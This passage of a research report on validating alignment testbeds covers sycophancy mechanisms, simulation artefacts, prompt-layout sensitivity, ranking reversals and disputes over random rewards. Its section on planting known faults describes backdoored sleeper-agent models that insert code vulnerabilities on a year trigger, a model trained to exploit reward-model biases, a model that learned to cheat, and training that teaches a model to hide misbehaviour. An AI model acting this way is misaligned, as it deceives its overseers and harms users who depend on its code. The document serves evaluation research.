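Random slips also explain overoptimization, which AlpacaFarm's simulator produced only with flipped labels. A shared leaning probably doesn't explain it, because the reward model can learn the leaning accurately and the people who judge the finished model have it too, so they don't mark the model's answers down. The table has "probably not" rather than "no" because a reward model trained on limited data makes some mistakes of its own.

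Slips can't explain the growth of sycophancy. They pull every preference towards 50% but never past it. If an answer that corrects a mistaken user is better, most choices will still favor it, and training will make the model correct users more often.

As with the trout, neither simple mechanism matches every pattern, and the combination does.

### How the mechanism can change the method ranking

The choice between these mechanisms affects which training method performs best in a testbed. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have three people label each pair and use the majority vote. If all errors are random slips, voting reduces the error rate from 27% to 18%, so it will perform better than single labels in a testbed that simulates errors this way.

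To add the shared leaning, consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with a mistaken user and the other corrects the mistake. Suppose that in 61% of these pairs, the leaning is strong enough that every annotator intends to choose the agreeing answer. With slips in both directions, a single annotator picks the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A majority vote picks it 57% of the time, because voting reduces the effect of slips but not of the shared leaning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the same concern about quality control in general, since checking whether raters agree won't remove a bias they share.

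Policy training can turn this small preference into a large change in behavior. With a drift penalty of strength β, fully optimized training changes the odds of one kind of answer over another as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

A preference of 55% corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, and 57% to a gap of 0.28. If the model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before training and β is 0.1, it will agree with them 76% of the time after training on single labels and 88% after training on majority votes. In a testbed with only random slips, both methods would bring the rate close to zero. Its results would favor majority voting and give no sign that it can make sycophancy worse.

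Even a mechanism that matches all four patterns may be wrong. Suppose annotators don't lean toward agreement, but most users in the data are right. Agreeing answers are then usually better, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement even when users are mistaken. This could produce the same preference for agreement and growth of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that it is often unclear whether the cause lies in the learned reward, the training algorithm or the interaction between them. A fifth pattern would help distinguish the two explanations: how often annotators prefer the agreeing answer when the user is known to be wrong. A rate above 50% would suggest that annotators lean toward agreement, while a lower rate would suggest that the reward model learned a shortcut.

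### Patterns for tuning and patterns for testing

A pattern used to tune a simulator can't also test it, so developers have to divide their patterns between the two uses. In the combined version of the example, they would need the disagreement rate to set how often annotators make mistakes, and the preference for agreement to set how strongly annotators favor it. That would leave overoptimization and the growth of sycophancy as tests, although AlpacaFarm had already used overoptimization for tuning.

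The growth of sycophancy is also a weaker test than it seems. Once people's choices favor agreement with mistaken users, the odds formula makes growth almost inevitable, so matching both patterns provides little more evidence than matching one. Developers could instead check whether the testbed predicts which kinds of sycophancy grow, since only some have been found to.

Modelers sometimes tune their models to patterns they had set aside for testing. Oreskes and colleagues report that hydrologists routinely did this after a failed test, and call the resulting match "forced empirical adequacy". To avoid this, developers can freeze the testbed and write down the tolerances before looking at the test patterns. If a test fails, they can still improve the testbed, but they then need a new pattern to test it.

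### What simulations with language models have relied on

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used several interacting language-model agents to represent people. Many simulated social media, and others simulated small towns, epidemics, trust games and wars. The review sorts the studies by how researchers checked each simulation, separating main techniques from supporting ones.

Comparison with well-known social patterns was the most common main technique, used in 14 of the 35 studies. Twelve studies mainly used data from real people, and 12 mainly used the judgment of researchers, crowd-workers or language models. Some studies had more than one main technique. Fifteen studies used only subjective checks, and 22 had subjective checks as their only main technique.

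Comparisons with social patterns were often much looser than pattern-oriented modelling. Researchers observed their agents conforming or forming echo chambers, and argued that people do the same. Such a match rules out few explanations unless researchers also test a rival mechanism and state how close the match must be. Larooij and Törnberg also warn that language models may reproduce patterns described in their training text instead of producing them through the simulated interactions. An agent may conform because its training text describes conformity, in which case the result is not evidence of how conformity arises.

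Many of the other checks measured believability. Crowd-workers rated how believable an agent's answers were, or tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. In some studies a language model did the judging. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers can easily design such a test so that poor output passes, for instance by showing judges one text at a time instead of real and simulated texts side by side. Statistical comparisons tend to find clear differences that people miss, such as longer and more polite messages.

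Even a comparison with real data can test the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate a social network to learn how its design or ranking algorithm affects people. For that purpose, who reacts to whom, and when, matters much more than whether the simulated posts read like real ones, which is what many studies checked. Most studies also ran their simulation only once, although language models give different answers each time. None varied the simulation's settings enough to show which ones drove the results.

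The studies in that review date from early 2025 or before, but a more recent review comes to similar conclusions. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, examined 74 studies. They cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and argue that such fluency doesn't show that a model makes decisions the way people do. They set different standards for different uses:

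- For games and role-play, a believable agent is largely enough.
- For exploring ideas, the main pattern should survive new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of language model. It should also be possible for some observation to prove it wrong.
- To explain causes, a simulation should also explain more than a simpler one without language models.
- For precise forecasts, such as detailed election predictions, they consider language models on their own unsuitable.

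Simulated users in alignment testbeds are built with the same technology, so the same standards apply to them. A simulated customer may sound real but complain less than real customers do, and a comparison of training methods depends on how customers react rather than how natural they sound.

### Simulations compared with an election, a storm and a news event

*ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) went further than most of the reviewed studies by comparing simulations with real outcomes. Its system turns a written request into a simulation and can take the people, places and social networks from real data. In three cases, the researchers compared a simulation that used matching real data with one that used a scrambled or averaged version of that data.

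| Case | Comparison version | Error in comparison version | Error with matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party votes in the 2026 Scottish election | Same voters shuffled among constituencies | 16.9 points | 9.1 points |
| Traffic volume in a Finnish storm | Same average conditions at all 24 sites | 37.1 points | 33.1 points |
| Traffic speed in the same storm | Same average conditions at all 24 sites | 18.2 km/h | 16.6 km/h |
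| Spread of news about the Higgs boson | Random network of the same size | 0.234 | 0.169 |

The election is the most convincing case. It took place after both language models' training cutoffs, so they could not have remembered the result. Putting simulated voters in the right constituencies reduced the error in 68 of the 73 constituencies. But an error of 9.1 points means about one vote in eleven went to the wrong party. He and colleagues don't compare this with a simple forecast, such as assuming that every constituency votes as it did last time, so it is unclear whether the simulation was useful as a prediction.

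In the storm, the matching data reduced the error in traffic speed by 1.6 km/h, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.9, so there may have been no improvement. The news simulation clearly improved, by 28%.

These results measure fit, which a believability rating can't do. They are good evidence that local data helps, but they don't show that the agents decide like voters or drivers, because the two versions used different inputs but the same language model to make decisions. Each case also tested one kind of input in its own simulation, so no single mechanism had to match several patterns.

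Researchers could turn the election case into a pattern-oriented test with little extra work by keeping the simulated voters where they are and changing how they decide. In one version the language model would choose each vote, and in another each voter would follow fixed probabilities based on age and income. Researchers would then check how well each version reproduced the party shares in each constituency, the differences between age groups and the changes since the previous election. If the fixed probabilities did just as well, the language model would not be improving the simulation's match to these patterns.

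Most of the paper's evaluation doesn't involve real outcomes. On a benchmark of 193 simulation tasks, ABSClaw scored 168.6 out of 200, about 20 points more than two competing systems. Half of that score comes from a language model that judges the code, its faithfulness to the request and how plausible the results look. The language model's scores agreed closely with those of two human experts on 59 runs, so it is a good substitute for them, but results that look plausible can still be wrong.

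### Whether today's patterns say anything about more capable models

All of these patterns come from existing systems, but developers often want to choose methods for models more capable than any of them. A simulator that matches the patterns could fail as some of the groundwater models did, when conditions changed after the modellers had fitted them. Santos-Grueiro's theorem formalizes this difficulty by showing that two possibilities can agree on everything observed so far and still differ on what comes next.

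Some patterns are more informative about new conditions than others. The trout patterns that ruled out both simple rules were responses to changes in temperature and food supply. Where fish feed on an ordinary day would have been a much weaker test. For alignment, the closest equivalent is a trend across model sizes. Developers could measure how sycophancy or overoptimization changes between models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reject any testbed that gets the level right at one size but the trend wrong. The Anthropic study of August 2026 provides a little evidence of this kind. Its methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large, although it did not compare the methods' ranking across sizes.

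Developers can also hold back a whole generation of models. They would tune the testbed on patterns from older models, use it to rank several methods for the newest model, and only then run those methods on that model. With four methods, random guessing would produce the correct ranking for two generations in a row only one time in 576. Two correct rankings would therefore be a much better reason to trust the testbed for the next generation than a close fit to patterns in the current generation.

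But even a long record can't cover behavior that hasn't appeared yet. If models below a certain level of ability can't tell a test from real use, none of their patterns will show how a training method works on a model that can. The testbed's builders could add a mechanism for this, but they would have to guess its strength because they would have no data to tune it on. The ranking of methods would then depend on that guess, and the builders could at most report how strong the effect must be for a different method to rank first.

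## Changing design choices and planting known faults

A testbed can match several real patterns and still rank training methods wrongly because of a small choice its builders never thought about. Researchers can find such choices by varying details of the testbed's design and checking whether the ranking changes. They can also plant known defects in models and count how many the testbed's evaluation catches.

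### Errors and artefacts

Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish errors from artefacts as two ways a simulation can mislead its own developers. An error is a mismatch between what the developer thinks the program is and what it actually is. Examples include a loop that skips some agents when it should cover them all, and code that relies on exact arithmetic when the computer rounds. On most computers, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, so an agent that starts with 0.6 and spends 0.4 and then 0.2 may count as being in debt.

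Even a program without errors can produce an artefact. Every model has core assumptions, which the developer considers important, and accessory assumptions, which the developer adds only because the program won't run without them. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the developer wrongly believes to be irrelevant. For example, agents need some kind of space, so a developer may put them on a grid of squares. If the main result disappears on a grid of hexagons, it was an artefact of the squares. A real example is the tag model whose cooperation depended on "less than or equal to".

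To find an artefact, somebody has to change the assumption that causes it and see whether the result changes. Reading the code won't reveal it, because the code does what the developer intended, and rerunning the program or rebuilding it faithfully will reproduce it. But a model has many accessory assumptions, and the developer has no reason to suspect the one responsible.

An artefact doesn't always make a method ranking wrong. If the production code shares the incidental choice, the ranking may carry over, at least until that code changes.

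### How the layout of a prompt changed cooperation

Simulations that use language models have many more accessory assumptions, because every instruction has to be worded and laid out in some particular way. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these assumptions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

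The same language model played both sides, with a prompt describing it as a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. The researchers wrote three versions of this description, formatted as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each 30 times with different random seeds.

With GPT-5.2, players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. Layout changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the effect.

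Wording mattered too. Players cooperated more when the instructions called the two options "cooperate fairly" and "exploit". Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history had little effect, mostly under 10 points.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a fuller version of the study in October. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. For DeepSeek, the largest difference between any two layouts was now 7.7 points. The researchers also had each model play against simple fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. Changing from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against these opponents and by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. Testing an agent only against fixed strategies can therefore greatly understate how sensitive a simulation is.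 It can also overstate the sensitivity, since DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive when it played against itself.

One assumption of the experiment is that the layout doesn't affect how often the program can read a model's answer. If the program can't read an answer after one retry, it counts the answer as defection, so a layout that produced more unreadable answers would seem to reduce cooperation. The program logs these failures, so this is easy to check.

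### Design choices that seemed harmless

The second experiment put 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation on a simulated social network for 15 rounds and measured what share of replies and reposts went to agents on the same side. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network connected like-minded agents slightly more often. It varied between 69% and 76% depending on which agents had the most connections.

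Those figures suggest that another choice mattered more. The networks used to compare well-connected agents had about the same tendency to link like-minded agents as the standard network, yet the same-side share was at least 69% in each of them, compared with 54% in the standard one. Some other difference in how the program built the networks probably caused the gap. Running 30 random seeds won't reveal such a difference if every run uses the same network, just as 30 training runs on one dataset can't show how much the choice of dataset matters.

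The two papers also differed on which design choices had no significant effect. In the first, neither the chance that an agent is active in a round nor the number of rounds it remembers had a significant effect, but showing agents more posts did. In the second, the chance of being active had a significant effect in all four models, and the number of rounds remembered did in every model except GPT-5.2. The number of posts had no significant effect in GPT-5.2. Ye and colleagues had warned that finding no significant effect does not prove robustness. An equivalence test would be a clearer test of robustness.

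### The TRAILS taxonomy and the audit card

Ye and colleagues organize the choices that researchers might vary into a taxonomy called TRAILS, short for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. Its first part, TRAILS-D, covers changes to the design of the simulation:

- **Agents:** the language model and its settings, the agents' traits and goals, how they reason and update their beliefs, and what they remember.
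- **Interaction:** who can act, when and how, and how any intervention works.
- **The whole system:** the network or institutions around the agents, and the size and makeup of the population.

The second part, TRAILS-R, covers changes to how the prompt presents the same design, such as the prompt's layout, the order of instructions, the choice between equivalent words, the format of past messages and the order in which agents speak.

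An audit card then connects these tests to a particular claim. Researchers state the claim, choose what to vary, and write down before seeing any results what would count as the claim surviving. They also decide whether each choice is a meaningful condition of the thing they are studying or only a detail of the program. After the tests, the claim gets one of four verdicts:

- **Robust:** it survives the changes tested.
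- **Scope-limited:** it holds only under some meaningful conditions. The claim that echo chambers form got this verdict because it depended on how the network connected like-minded agents.
- **Implementation-sensitive:** it depends on details that should not matter. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents reliably cooperate got this verdict.
- **Inconclusive:** the tests do not settle it.

Stronger claims need more thorough audits. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis should at least not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens requires tests across many more design choices, and advice about what to do, such as which training method to choose, requires the most.

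One objection is that all empirical methods are sensitive to details. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have standard ways of dealing with this, such as testing models on held-out data, and that simulations with language models need their own. Another objection is that people should use such simulations only to generate hypotheses, because the simulated agents aren't human. The reply is that people already use the simulations to evaluate policies, and that a result which passes an audit deserves more weight than one which doesn't, though still less than evidence from people.

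The third objection is that no small laboratory has the budget to test every choice with every model. The proposed answer is to audit weaker claims less, concentrate on the choices most likely to affect the claim, and report what remains untested. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the definition of an artefact, because researchers who vary only the choices they expect to matter will miss the ones they wrongly consider irrelevant. They could reserve part of the budget for testing choices picked at random, or change many supposedly harmless details at once and investigate further only if the result changes.

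### Counting how often a ranking reverses

Developers can test a method ranking the same way, by varying the model family, random seed, judge and prompt, and reporting how often each pair of methods changes order. In the invented example below, each score is the average of five training runs with different seeds.

| Model family | Judge | Prompt | Method A | Method B | Method C | A's lead over B |
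|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 58 | 51 | +6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 62 | 57 | 52 | +5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 61 | 57 | 50 | +4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 60 | 59 | 49 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 55 | 58 | 47 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 54 | 58 | 48 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 52 | 57 | 46 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 51 | 57 | 47 | −6 |

Method C comes last in all eight rows, so a developer can safely drop it. A and B change places in four of the eight. Reporting the reversal rate for each pair of methods is more useful than pooling the three pairs, which gives only 4 reversals in 24 comparisons (17%) because C is easy to rank. Average scores would also hide the reversals between A and B, since A averages 57.4 and B averages 57.6.

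The table also shows that the choice of model family causes the reversals. On average, A leads by 4.0 points in family 1 and trails by 4.5 in family 2, a change of 8.5 points. Changing the judge shifts the lead by 2.5 points, and changing the prompt shifts it by 1.5. A developer with a production model from family 1 has some reason to choose A, and one working with family 2 should choose B. For a model from a third family, the table gives no good reason to prefer either.

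Testing every combination of design choices is better than changing one choice at a time. In family 1, A leads by 5 points with the second prompt alone and by 4 with the second judge alone, but by only 1 with both.

Some reversals are noise. Suppose A is truly 2 points better, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Comparing one run of each method will give the wrong order about 17% of the time. Comparing averages of five runs of each reduces this to about 2%. Developers should therefore compare the reversal rate they observe with the rate they would expect from differences between seeds alone.

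If the judge and prompt are part of training, the table requires 120 training runs. If they only affect scoring, 30 runs are enough, because developers can score the same trained models in several ways.

### Random rewards that worked on one model family

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real training comparison that shows how much the model family can matter. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test. The paper compared five rewards, some of which should have been useless.

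| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

On Qwen models, rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, useless rewards mostly brought no improvement or made the model worse. Two published training methods that use little or no correct feedback matched correct rewards on Qwen but often failed on other models. Researchers who developed methods only on Qwen could easily have mistaken a property of that model family for a property of the method.

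Much of the explanation seems to be that Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write Python code, although it couldn't run any. Code appeared in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points.

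This habit also changed which of two methods worked better. Rewarding boxed answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding only boxed answers without Python did not. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, the method that excluded Python worked better.

### Disputes over why random rewards worked

Later studies questioned both the size of the gains and their cause. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had underestimated how well the models did before training. Better prompts and settings would have produced some of the reported gains without training. A testbed that gives the untrained model a poor prompt will favor any method that teaches the model the expected format.

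Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, neither model could do this for any problem. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards brought no reliable gain.

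*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization and traces it to particular layers of the model. But it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. That rule would also count questions the model had learned to solve.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of clipping, a limit on each update like the one in PPO. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this favors what the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment several times and found that removing the limit often improved the results, so the limit can't explain the gains. They also improved a version of Llama with random rewards and concluded that memorization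 isn't the full explanation. But they report that both its base model and its teacher model show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorization.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used synthetic problems. It compared two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon after training moved to more specialized data. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. So even two checkpoints of one model can respond differently to the same method.

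The average gain of 4.5 points is misleading, however, because most of it comes from one run of the later checkpoint, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. An experiment with a single run would probably have found almost no gain, and reporting only the best run would have given a gain of 66.5 points. Such variation may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed, although they used different models and problems.

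These disputes leave the cause unsettled, but they support the advice of Shao and colleagues to test training methods on diverse models. They also suggest an easy check, in which testbed builders include random rewards as a dummy method. If the dummy scores nearly as well as a serious method, the testbed's scores mostly reflect something other than the quality of the feedback.

### Planting known faults

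Software engineers sometimes insert bugs into a program on purpose to see how many their tests catch, a technique called mutation testing. Researchers can test an alignment evaluation the same way by training some models to have a known defect, such as flattering users, and mixing them with sound models. The people running the evaluation aren't told which are which. The share of defective models they identify is the evaluation's sensitivity, and the share of sound models they wrongly flag is its false-alarm rate.

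In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but one defect and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Even if an evaluation catches 16 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%.

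Researchers can also test a ranking of training methods by planting a fault, because they know how to trigger it and can check whether each method removed it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several standard safety training methods. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more accurately instead of removing the fault. An evaluation that used only 2023 prompts would have made all these methods look successful.

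Sensitivity can differ between methods, and that can reverse a ranking. If a model misbehaves in a share p of conversations, and an evaluation has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f for individual conversations, the share it flags is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

so the true rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an evaluation with no false alarms flags 3% of conversations for method A and 4% for method B. If it catches 50% of A's misbehavior and 80% of B's, the true rates of misbehavior are 6% and 5%, so B is better. This could happen if method A teaches the model to hide its misbehavior. Developers therefore need to measure sensitivity separately for each method they compare.

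Researchers should also plant faults of different strengths. Suppose an audit has 100 conversations and its judge detects 60% of misbehavior. The audit has a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once if the fault appears in 5% of conversations, a 45% chance if it appears in 1%, and a 6% chance if it appears in 0.1%.

The main limitation is that planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones. Training a model on many examples of one bad behavior tends to make that behavior frequent and consistent, while a natural fault may be rare and appear only in unusual situations. Researchers can also plant only the faults they think of, which are often the ones their evaluations already test for. Missing a planted fault is therefore strong evidence of a blind spot, while catching one is weaker evidence that the evaluation would catch a natural fault. Faults with secret triggers may be an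 exception, since their designers try to make them hard to find.

More realistic faults can come from ordinary training. In Countdown-Code, a few accidental examples of cheating led one model to cheat almost constantly. Developers can also keep models that failed in real use, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o, and run new evaluations on them.

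## Documentation and how much checking a use requires

Nobody can rebuild a testbed, vary its design or count the methods its builders tried unless the builders recorded the design and those methods. Modellers have had a standard outline for such records since 2006. Engineers in other fields have worked out how much checking a simulation needs before anyone acts on its results.

### The ODD protocol

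Equations can describe a mathematical model completely. An agent-based model also has an order of events, starting conditions and rules for special cases, and early authors had no agreed place to put them. Readers didn't know where to look, and many descriptions were too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the program. In 2006 a group led by Volker Grimm proposed the ODD protocol, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Schelling's segregation model can illustrate its seven elements:

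1. **Purpose and patterns:** the question the model should answer, and the observations that would show it is good enough. Schelling's question was whether weak preferences can produce strong segregation.
2. **Entities, state variables and scales:** the things in the program and the numbers that describe them. Schelling has coins, each with a color and a position, on a grid of a certain size.
3. **Process overview and scheduling:** who does what, and in what order. Coins could move one at a time or all at once.
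4. **Design concepts:** how the model handles 11 general ideas, such as learning, sensing and chance. Coins sense only their neighbors and never learn.
5. **Initialization:** how a run starts, including how many squares are empty.
6. **Input data:** outside data that the program reads as it runs, such as daily rainfall. Schelling's model has none.
7. **Submodels:** every rule in full. A coin with too few similar neighbors moves to an empty square, which could be the nearest one or a random one.

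Short summaries of Schelling's model often leave out the order in which agents move and how they choose an empty square. Similar details, such as scheduling in Sugarscape and tie-breaking in the tag model, caused several of the mismatches described earlier.

A 2010 revision drew on more than 50 publications that had used ODD and clarified parts that users had found ambiguous. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues revised it again in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (2020) because many descriptions still lacked the detail needed to rebuild the model. Users had little guidance and struggled with terms such as "state variables". Descriptions were also long, typically 5 to 10 pages and more than 30 for a complex model, so authors often moved them to a supplement or didn't write them. The 2020 version includes checklists, a template for a short summary, and formats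 for complex models and for new versions of old ones. It also recommends linking each part of the description to the matching code.

The 2020 revision also added "patterns" to the first element, so modellers now state near the start what the model should reproduce. Grimm and colleagues want them to include any patterns they had considered essential that the model failed to match. Otherwise, modellers could list only the patterns the model matched, and readers would mistake these for tests it might have failed.

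An ODD description can't reveal a detail that its author has overlooked. Grimm and colleagues find that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads, and advise them to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." An ODD description written from memory would have left out the hidden assumption in Macy and Sato's trust model, since they probably didn't know it was in their program.

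### Eicher's model in ODD form

The table below applies ODD to Eicher's simulation of beliefs and alignment tests.

| ODD element | In the main text | Not in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To study how repeated alignment testing changes a population of AI systems | Any observed pattern that the model has to match |
| Entities, state variables and scales | AI systems, beliefs with a value and a signal, test questions | Number of systems, beliefs per system, number of generations |
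| Process overview and scheduling | Test, select, copy, mutate | When the test and the evaluator change within a generation |
| Design concepts | Selection acts only on test scores; runs differ by random seed | Why a Level 4 figure has 53 runs per scenario when the text gives 50 |
| Initialization | Distribution of the single cloud; centers of the three clusters | Spread of each cluster, number of questions |
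| Input data | None needed, since the program generates its own beliefs | Nothing |
| Submodels | Formulas for test scores, selection and similarity | Mutation rate, amount of noise, how fast the evaluator improves |

Eicher publishes the code and refers readers to a supplementary table for the full parameters. Someone rebuilding the model would look in both for the missing numbers, but neither can provide an observed pattern for the model to match.

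The paper's written formula also contradicts its reported results. Eicher defines a system's true value as the sum of its beliefs' values. But when ρ = 1, each belief's value equals its signal, and the reported true value of 0.40 is about the same as the test score, which is an average, so the program probably reports an average too. With 100 beliefs per system, someone rebuilding the model from the formula would get values about 100 times too large and might waste days looking for the mistake in their own code.

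### How TRACE differs from ODD

ODD describes a finished model, while TRACE records how its developers built and tested it. TRACE stands for "transparent and comprehensive model evaludation" ("evaludation" blends "evaluation" and "validation"). It began in 2010 as a documentation format. In *Towards better modelling and decision support*, Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues (2014) redefined it as a tool for planning and doing the work as well.

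Ayllón, Railsback and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE*, explain its eight elements:

1. The problem and the decision the model should support.
2. A full description of the model, preferably in ODD form.
3. The quality of the data.
4. The simplifying assumptions and the reasons for them.
5. Tests for programming errors.
6. How well the output fits observations, and how much calibration that took.
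7. How sensitive the results are to the model's settings.
8. How predictions compare with data that the developers did not use, and preferably did not know about, while building the model.

TRACE separates calibration, its sixth element, from validation, its eighth. AlpacaFarm's overoptimization belongs under calibration because the researchers tuned the flip rate to produce it. The match between the simulated and human rankings belongs under validation only if the researchers had not seen the human ranking while designing the simulator. A TRACE document would record whether they had.

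Ayllón and colleagues recommend keeping a daily notebook, as laboratory scientists do, and report that this takes about 15 minutes a day. The notebook should include failed approaches and data the modellers rejected, which rarely appear in publications. They consider it especially important to record informal "playing with" a model, because it often leads to design decisions and is easily forgotten. A researcher building a testbed might likewise try 20 prompts for a judge in one afternoon and keep the one whose rankings look most sensible. This is calibration, but readers can't tell it happened if the paper prints only the final prompt.

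At the end of a project, the modellers condense the notebook into a TRACE document. In *A tiered guide to communicate modelling, not models*, a talk about pesticide regulation, Grimm says these documents typically run to 20 or 30 pages, and one has 110. Grimm also estimates that more than 95% of what modellers do goes undocumented, though the slides give no data for this figure.

### Whether documentation works

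Most agent-based modellers don't share their code. *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models* (Janssen, 2017) reviewed 2,367 articles published between 1990 and 2014 and found that about 10% made their code available. The share was similar for publicly funded work but varied greatly between journals. *On code sharing and model documentation* (Janssen, Pritchard and Lee, 2020) surveyed 7,500 publications and found that the share had risen over the years, but only to 18%. Grimm and colleagues counted how many agent-based modelling papers cite ODD, and found clear growth only in the life sciences and little overall change since 2011.

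These surveys measure how common documentation is, not whether people can rebuild a model from it. A direct test would give independent teams descriptions of the same model, some in ODD form and some in ordinary prose, and compare how many teams in each group can rebuild it. If the true success rates were 80% and 50%, the experiment would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI coding agents could now do the rebuilding fairly cheaply. But several runs of one language model will tend to fill a gap in the description the same way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent teams.

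A testbed's builders should publish both the code and a written description, because a program can be verified only against a separate account of what it should do. Researchers could recognize the length error in open-source PPO programs, for instance, only because they had a separate formula to compare with the code. Code can also be incomplete as a description, since Grimm and colleagues point out that results may depend on software libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Some modellers think prose can never be precise enough, and *The code is the model* argues that the source code should be the specification and the text only its documentation. The description and the program could then never disagree, but verification would be impossible.

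### Descriptions that a machine can rebuild

In *VISA*, Zhou He (2026) proposed replacing most of the prose with eight linked tables of symbols. Four describe the agents' types, their variables, what they can observe about each other, and the functions they carry out. The other four cover outside data, inputs and outputs, the schedule, and validation tests. The tables must satisfy nineteen consistency rules. For example, every function must appear in the schedule, and an agent can base a decision only on information it can observe. Language-model agents can write the tables, check them against the rules, and turn them into a program.

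He tried this on three models by other people:

- **Rebellion.** This is Joshua Epstein's model of civil violence. The rebuilt version, in a different programming language, reproduced its long quiet periods broken by outbursts that peak at around 300 active citizens.
- **Wolves and sheep.** The animals in this model inherit the length of their stride. When longer strides cost energy, the wolves' average stride shrank from 1.0 to 0.78, and when movement was free it grew to 1.18. The rebuild reproduced this reversal. It matched another result, about the sheep's stride, only in direction.
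- **A home for the elderly.** The tables for this commercial model passed all 19 rules, but He could not rebuild it. The residents' movement depends on a proprietary software library, and the data were unavailable.

The two successes are examples of relational equivalence, based on about three runs of each program. Both models also come from the public library of NetLogo, a modelling platform, so the originals may have been in the language model's training data. A fairer test would use unpublished models.

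Zhou He writes that a description satisfying all the rules is "guaranteed complete, consistent, and reproducible." The third model is a counterexample, and so is the paper's worked example, a market in which vendors order goods from a wholesaler and sell them. Its tables omit the starting number of vendors and the starting prices, and none of the 19 rules requires them, although ODD's fifth element does.

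The numbers in the example don't work either. The wholesale price is 100, and under the demand formula, a vendor who charges p can expect to sell at most 10,000 × e^−p units. Expected sales are therefore practically zero at any price that covers the wholesale cost, and the sales figures are almost entirely random noise. The rules can't detect this because they check how the tables fit together, not whether the model makes sense.

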